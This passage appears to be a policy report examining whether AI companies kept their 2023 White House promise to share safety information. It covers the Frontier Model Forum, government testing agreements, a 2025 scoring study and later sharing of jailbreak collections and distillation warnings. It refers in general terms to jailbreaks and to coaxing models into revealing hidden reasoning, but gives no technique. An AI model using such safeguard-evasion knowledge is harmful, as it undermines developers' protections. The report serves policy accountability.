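# Did AI companies share safety information as they promised the White House in 2023?

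## The 2023 promise and the bodies companies had joined by the end of 2024

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises on safety, security and public trust that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 and 2024. They apply to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or computer code, and carry no penalty for ignoring them. The second, the sharing commitment, covers what companies tell one another and governments about the risks they find.

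A promise to share safety information is useful because companies otherwise have reasons to withhold it. A developer may discover that its model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, or that a certain kind of request gets the model to ignore its safeguards (a jailbreak). Other developers could often use that knowledge to protect their own models, and a government could use it to prepare. But the discovery is embarrassing to the company, useful to its rivals and sometimes dangerous to publish.

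### Who signed

Sixteen companies, the signatories, accepted the commitments in three rounds. The White House announced the first seven in a fact sheet on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

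Some of these companies train the largest models in the world, while others largely do not develop models at all, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* All sixteen made the same eight promises. The first is to red-team models (attack them on purpose to find their faults), and the second is the sharing commitment. The other six cover guarding model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made content, publishing reports on models, researching societal risks and using AI to work on society's greatest challenges.

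### What the text requires

The sharing commitment in the White House's July 2023 document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, consists of a heading and four sentences. They differ a good deal in strength.

Under the heading, companies "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on three subjects. The first and broadest is trust and safety risks, an industry term for harms to users and the public. The second is dangerous or emergent capabilities, which are skills that could do serious damage or that appear in a model without anyone having aimed for them. The third is attempts to circumvent safeguards, including jailbreaks. Under the wording "work toward", companies have to make an effort but don't have to achieve a set result. A company that exchanges warnings with its rivals every week meets that standard, and one that has held a few meetings about how to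 set up such an exchange arguably does too. It is also unclear from the heading whether each company must share information with both companies and governments or with just one of the two.

In the first sentence below the heading, the companies only recognise that information sharing, common standards and best practices are important. In the second, they "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism", and an outsider can check whether a company has done so. The forum's purpose, however, is to develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The commitment gives the example of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

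The promise mentions risk information again only in its third sentence, which says the forum "can facilitate" technical working groups and the sharing of news about advances in capabilities and emerging threats. "Can" describes something the forum is able to do. The last sentence says companies "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", which leaves the company to judge what is appropriate.

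Joining a forum is therefore the only firm duty in the text. A company could join a body that writes guidelines for red-teaming, never tell anyone about a single jailbreak, and still have done everything the wording plainly requires. The text sets no deadline or minimum quantity of information, names no recipient, and does not require a company to report afterwards what it shared. In the sixth commitment, by contrast, the companies promise to publish a report for every significant new model release within scope, and the text lists what the report should contain, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The drafters could evidently say when a promise applied and what it covered when they wanted to. They may not have done so here because, on 21 July 2023, nobody had yet announced the industry forum that most of the first signatories would join, and the government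 institute that now tests models did not exist.

The fact sheets for both 2023 rounds were worded more firmly than the commitment itself. In them, the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments". A reader would expect the companies to share warnings, which the commitment does not require.

Early readers interpreted the information-sharing commitment differently. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), from the law firm WilmerHale, summarised it as an agreement to share standards and best practices. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, said the companies had also promised to share findings about how malicious users could get round safeguards. The commitment's heading supports GovAI's reading, while the sentence containing the word "commit" supports WilmerHale's. WilmerHale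 also called the commitments as a whole "broadly worded" and noted that they lacked any enforcement mechanism, but judged them the administration's most serious step so far towards regulating AI.

The eight companies that signed in September 2023 accepted a slightly weaker version. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the forum can facilitate sharing only in a manner consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The reference to contracts matters because a company could cite a confidentiality clause with a customer or supplier to justify withholding information. A new passage in the preamble also recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. When the administration announced that Apple had signed, it did not specify which of the two wordings Apple had accepted.

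### How long it lasts, and which models it covers

Neither version has an expiry date. The companies state only that they intend to keep the commitments until binding rules cover "substantially the same issues". President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was rescinded after the change of administration, but Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments remained in place. As late as 29 September 2026, the federal government was still relying on promises. President Trump and leaders of six companies, five of them signatories of the 2023 commitments, signed a new voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord left open whether those steps should become law. The 2023 clause does not name a jurisdiction, so a company could argue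 that a foreign or state law has already released it. That reading is strained because the document's preamble is about American executive action and bipartisan legislation. The more natural reading is that the sharing commitment still holds.

The scope clause is harder to apply. In the July version, commitments that "mention particular models" cover only generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. The drafters gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September version replaces the industry frontier with each company's own most advanced model. Read strictly, either limit would leave the sharing commitment with little to cover. People attack the safeguards of models they can use, and in July 2023 those were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which made up the frontier and so did not exceed it.

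The wording does not require so strict a reading. The limit applies only to commitments that mention particular models. The commitments on red-teaming, model weights, bug bounties, watermarking and public reports all refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The sharing commitment has no such phrase and mentions only risks, capabilities and threats in general. A company might argue that every dangerous capability belongs to some model, so sharing information about one involves a particular model. But the limit depends on whether the commitment itself mentions particular models. The better reading is that the limit does not apply to the sharing commitment, and that the commitment covers a jailbreak of an old, weak model as much as a discovery about a new one.

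### The Frontier Model Forum

Within the month, four of the first seven signatories, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, created an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, lists four objectives: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics and others, and supporting beneficial uses of AI. The companies also promised that in its first year the forum would establish "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI safety and risks among companies, governments and other interested parties. These mechanisms were to follow the practice of responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. By promising to build such a channel, the founders went further than the White House text, which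 only permits one.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The Forum's *Membership* also lists evidence of the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the Forum to six members. Few of the other ten signatories could meet the requirement for expertise and resources, and Inflection, one of the original seven, was not a member. Information that a member shared through the Forum could therefore directly reach at most five other companies.

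The Forum's four founding companies returned to disclosure on 25 October 2023, the date of OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). In the Forum's copy of their joint statement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, they reported that they were "developing a new responsible disclosure process" through which frontier developers could tell one another about vulnerabilities and potentially dangerous capabilities they had discovered, and what they had done to mitigate them. Some members had already discovered capabilities and mitigations related to national security, and the companies said this research could serve as a case study for refining the process. This comes close to admitting that they had something to share. The statement also introduced a research fund of more than $10 million, which the Forum presented as helping to fulfil a different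 White House commitment, on third-party discovery of vulnerabilities. It did not connect the disclosure process to any commitment.

The Frontier Model Forum's later descriptions of its work do not mention the disclosure process of October 2023. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum called information-sharing central to its mission and said that members "share lessons learned" and develop common understandings of how frontier AI might endanger the public. Its progress update of 29 August 2024 described five workstreams: biology, cyber threats, model security, safety evaluations, and safety frameworks, which are a company's written rules for handling severe risks. The update's passage on information-sharing is about telling the public and the policy community what the Forum has learned about best practice.

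By the end of 2024, the Forum had published general lessons in short papers on subjects such as security practices (July 2024), AI for cyber defence (November) and a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations (December). It also had standing groups of biosafety experts and cyber specialists, who could share more sensitive material privately and may well have told one another things their employers had not published. No formal agreement governed these exchanges until the Forum's members signed one in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report*. That was about twenty months after the founders had promised secure mechanisms within a year. The founders had said those mechanisms would include governments. Governments took part in some of the Forum's workshops and could read its papers, but the Forum described no channel for passing them confidential warnings.

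### The Institute Consortium and the memoranda

On 8 February 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a second, much larger body, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (the Institute Consortium). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* places it under the US AI Safety Institute, the new NIST body for testing advanced AI. The consortium began with more than 200 members. Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, reports that NIST picked them from more than 600 interested organisations.

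At least twelve signatories joined the government's AI safety consortium. *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks* (Shepardson, 2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, Nvidia and Palantir, and *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government's Consortium on Safety* (PYMNTS) adds Adobe, Salesforce and IBM. The Frontier Model Forum also joined. Apple joined more than five months before it signed the White House commitments, so it had already met their one firm requirement on sharing when it signed.

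The Institute Consortium fits that requirement almost exactly, because its work was guidance and standards. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* lists among its tasks guidance on how the various parties in an AI system's life cycle depend on one another. Crouse also quotes a description of the institute as a "data-sharing space" for AI creators, users, academics, government researchers and civil society. Participants could freely share measurement methods and draft guidelines there, and NIST would receive them along with everyone else. The consortium was poorly suited to sharing secrets, because a company with an unrepaired jailbreak would be unlikely to describe it to 200 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America.

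The non-binding memoranda of understanding that Anthropic and OpenAI each signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 were better suited to confidential information. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after public release, and for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest ways each company could make its models safer. NIST described the evaluations as building on the voluntary commitments, among other things.

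The US institute could also receive test results without relying on the memoranda. Before Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the UK institute tested the model and passed the results to the US institute under an information-sharing agreement, the company told Miller (2024) in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*. Two governments therefore held non-public findings about an unreleased model, which is close to what a reader of the 2023 fact sheets would have expected.

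An institute with access to a model finds only what its own testers have the time and skill to find, so it may miss problems the model's maker already knows about. The announcement mentions no duty for either company to report jailbreaks, incidents or internal test results. The memoranda also covered only two of the sixteen signatories and gave those two no way to pass warnings to each other.

### The first anniversary

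The press first reviewed the companies' progress on 22 July 2024, five weeks before the memoranda, when MIT Technology Review published *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkila, 2024). The article went through the commitments point by point and drew partly on interviews with the companies. It also included outside experts, among them Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan. *Hickok* (Hindi, 2024), a notice from the university, reports that she considered the commitments a good first step but said companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI.

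An article by Miller, a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, sets out the companies' case on sharing in some detail, using updates obtained from the original signers in November 2024. Six of the seven gave specifics. They named the Institute Consortium and the Frontier Model Forum, with its regular meetings. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pointed to their representatives on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Amazon had helped host workshops, one on how AI might contribute to biological threats and another on outside evaluations of models. Google mentioned its contributions to a national programme that gives researchers computing resources, and Meta mentioned a State Department partnership on inclusive AI. Neither has much to do with warning others about risks. Inflection sent only a general statement from its chief executive, Sean White, which covered safety evaluation, red-teaming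 and research but not sharing.

The examples under this heading were good evidence that the companies had joined forums, but weak evidence of sharing. Apart from Anthropic's account of the British tests, they were memberships, meetings and contributions to public projects, and none was a case of one company alerting another to a danger. The government was still content. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, called the commitments a much-needed source of information about the industry. His example, however, was the model card, a public report that accompanies a new model and falls under the sixth commitment.

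Outside reviewers wrote more about other promises than about information sharing, but their main complaint applies to it too. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI developers, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often implementing them weakly. Stein-Perlman's example in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was the bug bounty, a reward for people who report flaws. The commitment was worded so vaguely that a company could exclude many problems with its models and still arguably comply. Joining a forum that exchanges no warnings would likewise meet the information-sharing promise technically but weakly. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought voluntary testing could not suffice indefinitely and that external assessments "with teeth" would be needed.

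Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, told Transformer that the companies had adopted the outward signs of responsible development without much of the follow-through, and that they disclosed too little for anyone to track their compliance. He was talking about red-teaming, where outsiders at least had published summaries they could question. Outsiders can't learn about a warning sent privately between two companies, or from a company to an official, unless one of the parties mentions it.

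## How the 2025 study scored the sixteen companies

Two years after the first companies signed, Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford used public documents to score how well the signatories had kept their promises. They posted the study on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. A shortened version appeared in October in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. On the commitment to share safety information, the sixteen companies together earned 34 of 64 possible points, or 53%, almost exactly their average across all eight commitments.

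### How the scoring worked

The White House commitments rarely specify how much a company must do to meet them. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point and based on a phrase from the commitments. Scoring sixteen companies on every indicator produced 480 scores. The design follows the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier scorecard for AI developers that Bommasani and Klyman had worked on.

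The team used documents that were public by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and safety policies. They read a core set for each company, then used the AI search service Perplexity to find any they had missed, and checked the results by hand. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to judge companies on their own disclosures. They did not fully follow this rule for the sharing commitment, where nearly every point rests on a page from NIST or the Frontier Model Forum. However, both organizations are parties to the sharing arrangements and are about as reliable as the companies as sources.

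A zero means that the search found no document good enough to earn the point. It does not mean that the company did nothing.

Two authors scored every item separately, recording a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team called this substantial agreement and attributed many of the disputes to the commitments' vague wording. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people assigning points at random, at the study's average rate, would agree about half the time. The team also refined the criteria during scoring as disagreements came up.

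### The four sharing indicators

Four of the 30 indicators concern the sharing commitment:

- **Sharing with companies.** The company had to share non-public information about risks, capabilities or attempts to get round safeguards, and AI safety had to be the main purpose. Commercial partnerships did not count. Nine of the sixteen earned the point.
- **Sharing with governments.** The same conditions applied, and the sharing also had to go through a lasting channel that the company used on its own initiative. Two earned the point.
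- **Joining a forum.** The company had to belong to a body dedicated to standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. All sixteen earned the point.
- **A forum that shares risk information.** The forum had to limit who could join and control what members did with sensitive information. Seven earned the point.

| Companies | Shared with companies | Shared with governments | Joined a forum | Forum shares risk information | Score |
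|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| IBM, Salesforce, Scale AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | 50% |
| Stability AI | No | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir | No | No | Yes | No | 25% |

Every company earned its point for joining a forum by belonging to the Institute Consortium. Wang and colleagues gave no further points for the consortium because they found no evidence that its members exchanged sensitive information there. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum each earned two more points just for being members. Wang and colleagues justified one of those two points in a single sentence, stating that the Forum "shares information as desired".

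Anthropic and OpenAI earned the government point through their August 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. None of the other companies' contact with governments met the test. Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Scale AI sell services to the federal government, but nobody had published what those contracts required them to disclose. Cohere and Stability AI took part in a Senate forum on AI, but the Senate had initiated it and it was not ongoing. Nvidia contributed to a national research programme and worked with a defence research agency on detecting AI-made images, but neither involved passing on warnings.

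Joining a forum is the only one of the four indicators that the White House text plainly requires, and all sixteen companies passed it. They earned 18 of 48 points (37.5%) on the other three, which go further than the text. The commitment does not require shared information to be non-public or a channel to government to be lasting. It also permits, but does not require, a forum to share risk information, so a company could lose that point without breaking any promise. The stricter standard is still useful because it is close to what the 2023 fact sheets led the public to expect. But a score such as Adobe's 25% measures how little sharing the public could see, and does not show that Adobe broke three quarters of its commitment.

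### Meta's claim that publishing is sharing

Meta said it had kept the sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave sharing points only for information that went beyond public disclosure, so they credited Meta's material under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. For the same reason, Salesforce got no sharing points for publishing more than twenty articles that governments and other companies might find useful.

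Meta's reading has some merit. The commitment doesn't mention secrecy, and a published report reaches every company and government at once, while a warning sent through the Forum reaches only its members. The study gives no credit for sharing to a developer that fixes a jailbreak and then publishes the details, even though that developer has warned everyone.

Even so, the study's rule is better. The companies had already promised public reports in the sixth commitment, so if publishing were enough for both, the sharing commitment would add almost nothing beyond joining a forum. Companies could also meet it without giving the most useful kind of warning, which is about an unfixed weakness that attackers could exploit if they read about it. Under the study's rule, Meta lost at most the point for sharing with governments, because its forum membership earned it the point for sharing with companies.

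### How well the points hold up

The largest doubt about the scores concerns the twelve of the 34 points that companies received for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. Its members did not sign their formal agreement on sharing information until March 2025, after the study's cut-off. Without those twelve points, the total falls to 22 of 64, or 34%. Anthropic and OpenAI drop to 50%, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft drop to 25%, level with Apple and Adobe.

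This is a sensitivity check, not a corrected score, because Forum members may have exchanged warnings informally before the agreement. The calculation shows how much the result depends on assuming that they did. For the Forum members whose entries give reasons, Wang and colleagues cite the Forum's general description of itself but no occasion when one company told another about a danger.

IBM and Salesforce earned their points for sharing information with companies through the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023. Its launch announcement lists more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including NASA, CERN and many universities, and stresses "open and transparent innovation". Some of the group's stated aims fit the indicator. SVConline quotes the founders as saying that more information sharing would help the community identify and reduce specific risks before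 products reach the public. Red Hat Research's *AI Alliance launches to advance open, safe, responsible AI* (2023) describes pooled knowledge on safety concerns and a platform for sharing solutions with researchers, developers and adopters around the world. But companies are unlikely to share secrets through a group set up to promote open science, and none of these descriptions mentions a private channel.

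On this evidence, AI Alliance membership does not meet the study's requirement that the information be non-public. The study also applied the requirement unevenly. Wang and colleagues refused Inflection the same point because its membership of the Partnership on AI, another multi-member body, did not appear to involve private sharing. Stability AI was a founding member of the AI Alliance but got no point for sharing with companies. To treat membership consistently, the study should have either given Stability AI the point or withheld it from IBM and Salesforce.

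Scale AI's point for sharing information with other companies looks like a clerical error. The point appears in the main results grid but not in the appendix table, which leaves it out on the grounds that Scale AI's partnerships were mainly commercial. Scale AI's overall score in the text, 36.7%, is 11 of 30 and matches the appendix. The published rate of nine companies in sixteen includes Scale AI. If the appendix is right, eight companies shared with others, Scale AI's sharing score is 25%, and the sharing total for all sixteen companies is 33 of 64, or 52%.

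The different versions of the study help to explain how this happened. In a text that matches the August version, with an overall average of 52%, Wang and colleagues credited seven companies with sharing with others, and neither Salesforce nor Scale AI was among them. The sharing total was then 32 of 64 points. In the later conference version, they report 56.3%, or nine companies, for sharing with companies, 12.5% for sharing with governments, 100% for joining a forum and 43.8% for joining a forum that shares risk information. The last figure corrects an error in the earlier text, which gave 37.5%, or six companies, while stating that seven had earned the point. These changes don't alter the general picture, but they show that one debatable judgement could move a company's score by 25 percentage points.

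Stability AI received its second point for pledging to share information on child sexual abuse material. This is a real trust and safety risk, and companies have good reason to handle such information privately. But Wang and colleagues justified the point by citing the company's commitments, which are not evidence that it shared anything. They also credited Inflection with working with Thorn, the child-protection charity behind Stability AI's pledges, but only under the separate indicator on protecting children.

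If a sceptical reader disallows the twelve Forum points, the three for IBM, Salesforce and Scale AI, and the one for Stability AI's pledges, eighteen points remain, or 28%. Sixteen of them are for joining the Institute Consortium and two are for the memoranda. This count is severe because it treats every doubtful case as a failure, but it is a fair estimate of how much the public record alone could establish at the end of 2024.

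### Access to models, and the British institute

The two government points raise a different problem, because the memoranda gave the US AI Safety Institute access to models, and Wang and colleagues counted that access as sharing information about risks. The points are defensible under the study's criteria, since an unreleased model is non-public and a government that tests one learns about its capabilities.

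Giving access is different from reporting known dangers, and NIST's announcement mentioned no duty to report. Among companies that gave access, one that reported every danger it knew of would have received the same score as one that reported none. A separate indicator for reporting would have distinguished them, though the study's evidence makes it doubtful that either company in NIST's announcement would have earned it.

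The government indicator also covers governments outside the United States, so dealings with the UK AI Safety Institute could also have counted. The clearest case before 2025 is the institute's testing of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The study left out that test, but this did not affect Anthropic's score because the company already had the point. The only British dealings considered under this indicator in the study's appendix are Inflection's written answers to the UK government before the November 2023 AI Safety Summit. Wang and colleagues judged that these answers did not show any non-public sharing. They also used policy papers that Meta and Microsoft had prepared for the same summit, but those were public.

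The reason given for Google's score mentions conferences and other meetings, and the reasons for Meta's and Microsoft's scores mention federal contracts. None of the three entries mentions whether the British institute had access to the company's models. If the institute had access under a lasting arrangement, that company would also earn a point by the standard applied to Anthropic and OpenAI. The count of two companies is therefore best read as a minimum.

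### Judging private conduct by public evidence

Private warnings rarely leave a public trace, so the more confidential a channel is, the less evidence of sharing a study of public documents will find. A company that shares information quietly may therefore score lower than one that talks about sharing.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment obliges companies to publish anything, so a company may have kept its other promises without leaving public evidence. They also accept that companies may have no right to reveal what they have told a government or another firm. But they argue that it is reasonable to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made these promises with a good deal of publicity and had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that most could probably reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

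The reply is a convincing argument for disclosure. A company could publish how many warnings it sent in a year, what kinds of recipients got them and what broad subjects they covered, without revealing any dangerous details. But missing evidence doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, so the scores don't reliably measure rates of compliance.

Scores for this commitment can also overstate what a company did, although the objection tends to assume that they only understate it. A Forum member that attended meetings but never passed on a warning would have received the same points as one that shared freely. Private conduct is hard to see, and the study gave the benefit of the doubt to companies that belonged to the right bodies.

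### Forum members and other signatories

In the conference version of the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% across all eight commitments and took the top six places. The ten non-members averaged 40.7%.

Part of the 34-point gap between members and non-members is built into the scoring, because membership alone satisfies two of the 30 indicators, worth 6.7 percentage points. Non-members averaged 1.3 points on the same two indicators, through the AI Alliance, Stability AI's pledges and the doubtful credit for Scale AI. The two indicators therefore account for a little over 5 points of the gap. The rest comes from other indicators, such as those on red-teaming, public reporting and rewards for finding flaws.

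The Forum admits only companies able to develop or deploy frontier models. These companies have larger safety teams and publish more about their models, so their scores don't show that joining the Forum made them keep their promises. All six Forum members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Wang and colleagues found that the July group averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the companies that signed in September. They suspect that the promises suited the July group's business better from the start.

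Companies whose main models produce no images or audio received full marks for watermarking by default, but the study made no similar allowance for sharing safety information. That seems right for a company like Cohere, which builds language models that people can jailbreak. It is harder on Palantir, which was not a frontier developer according to the study and may have had fewer discoveries of its own to share.

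### What the authors recommended

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future promises of this kind. Each promise should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Each should also be tailored to particular companies or to a role in the AI supply chain. They cite a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms. Finally, companies should report publicly on what they did, for instance six months after signing, and say whether they would have done it without the promise.

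The 2025 study cites, as a partial model, a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it says it has taken. The study notes that the page shows how Anthropic sees its own record and does not prove that the company met any standard. For the sharing commitment, such a report would be most useful if it separated belonging to a forum, having a private channel, and having used that channel, which the 2025 scores often combine.

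## What companies have told one another since March 2025

On 28 March 2025, three months after the 2025 study's evidence cut-off, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all six of its members had signed an agreement on sharing information about the risks of frontier AI. Eleven months later it reported that the members had used the agreement.

### The March 2025 agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Sharing is voluntary, and only members can take part.

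| Category | What it covers | Example | Nearest subject in the 2023 promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | A jailbreak | Attempts to circumvent safeguards |
| Threats | Unauthorised access to frontier models, or manipulation of them | Information about a likely attacker | Trust and safety risks, in part |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Skill at offensive cyberattacks | Dangerous or emergent capabilities |

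Two of the agreement's categories, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern, closely match the 2023 wording. The agreement covers only some of the trust and safety risks that the 2023 wording also included, because the Forum limited it to major risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It leaves out everyday harms such as fraud. Its threats category mostly covers people who try to break into models or tamper with them, which is closer to the White House commitment on guarding model weights.

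The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, defends the narrow scope. It argues that a vague mandate can give recipients too much material of little value, while a precise one brings together the teams that build the fixes. This approach is sensible for a working channel, but it leaves much of the 2023 information-sharing commitment to other bodies.

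The Forum has said less about the agreement as a legal document and has not published the text. In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, called the agreement a voluntary "side agreement" to which all members are party (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The term suggests that the agreement is separate from the membership rules, which would explain how the Forum can plan to let non-members join it.

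The rules are clearest on what recipients may do with the information. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards and detecting attacks. If a rival shared a jailbreak of its model, the recipient could use it to generate training data to fix the same weakness in its own model, but could not use what the jailbreak revealed about the rival's model to build a competing feature.

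The Frontier Model Forum describes the exchanges as confidential but has not said what happens to a company that leaks or misuses information. According to its annual report, the board consists of one executive from each of the six members, so the companies themselves would probably have to impose any penalty. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that never contributes does not appear to break the agreement.

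### What the members have exchanged

Before the agreement, the Forum had held briefings on lessons from members' publications, including Anthropic's work on several jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports, and had helped notify researchers at the other companies. These are rare cases in which the Forum has named both a company and a subject. The sharing was modest, though, because the material came from publications and the Forum did not say whether the other companies heard about it before the public did.

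The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reported that members had shared all three kinds of information. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories", or collections of jailbreaks. A collection is more useful than a single warning because a developer can test every jailbreak in it on its own model. The Forum said it had also used the agreement to build datasets for testing models and to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

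The Forum's report that companies had shared information is better evidence than the memberships that earned them points in the 2025 study. But the Forum didn't say how many warnings were shared, when, or who sent and received them. One company could have supplied nearly everything while the other five only received it. Outsiders also can't tell whether any warning arrived before attackers used the flaw. The May 2026 brief says the information led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't describe any of them.

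The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, had already noted this lack of detail. Its *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an indicator in the November 2025 AI Safety Index, lists the agreement and comments that details of its implementation and use "are unclear". The indicator covers incident reporting more broadly and does not separately rate how much each company told the others. Three months later, the Forum said that members had used the agreement, but did not say how much.

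The February update also announced a plan to pilot sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May the Forum was still working on this expansion, and it described the sharing among its own members as a pilot too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which lists entries up to 31 July 2026, includes no announcement of an outside participant or a new member. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published after a bill of 23 July 2026, lists the same six members and says that neither SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, nor any startup belongs.

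In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum explains that assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the method to CVSS, the common severity scale for software flaws. A shared scale should make private exchanges more useful, since a company that receives many jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first. The Forum is taking public comments on this first version until 21 December 2026.

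### Sharing about copied models

The most specific account of members sharing information came from the press. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers to give it the same abilities. The industry calls this adversarial when someone does it covertly, often in breach of the original developer's terms of service.

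In later spoken testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole said that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Both accounts can be true if the companies exchange signs of copying but decide separately how to respond.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that copying is a safety problem because a copier can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A copy may, for example, gain strong coding skills but learn little of the original's training to refuse harmful requests. Just Security adds that Chinese developers release such models for anyone to download, so companies cannot monitor their use as they can on their own services. Meserole also testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation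 had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. A shorter lead gives defenders less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities before they become widely available.

The companies have an equally plain commercial motive, and would want to stop copying even if their models were harmless. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from a national security think tank that supports the effort, calls distillation a significant business risk because many leading Chinese models are cheaper than American ones or free. The Forum's definitions also depend partly on permission, so distillation from an openly licensed model counts as authorised, although the new model could lose safeguards in that case too. LawAI, a legal research institute, questions the common assumption that distillation is theft.

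Information about copying fits the Forum's agreement, since details of suspicious accounts and the networks behind them can reveal unauthorised access. It fits the 2023 promise less well. Some copiers get round a protection by coaxing a model into revealing its hidden reasoning, but that protection serves to guard the developer's know-how at least as much as to protect the public. A warning about copying is best read as safety information when the copied ability is dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and as mainly commercial protection when it is not. In either case, sharing these warnings is weak evidence that companies have overcome their reluctance to help rivals, because each of the three had a financial reason to take part.

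### Why competitors hold back

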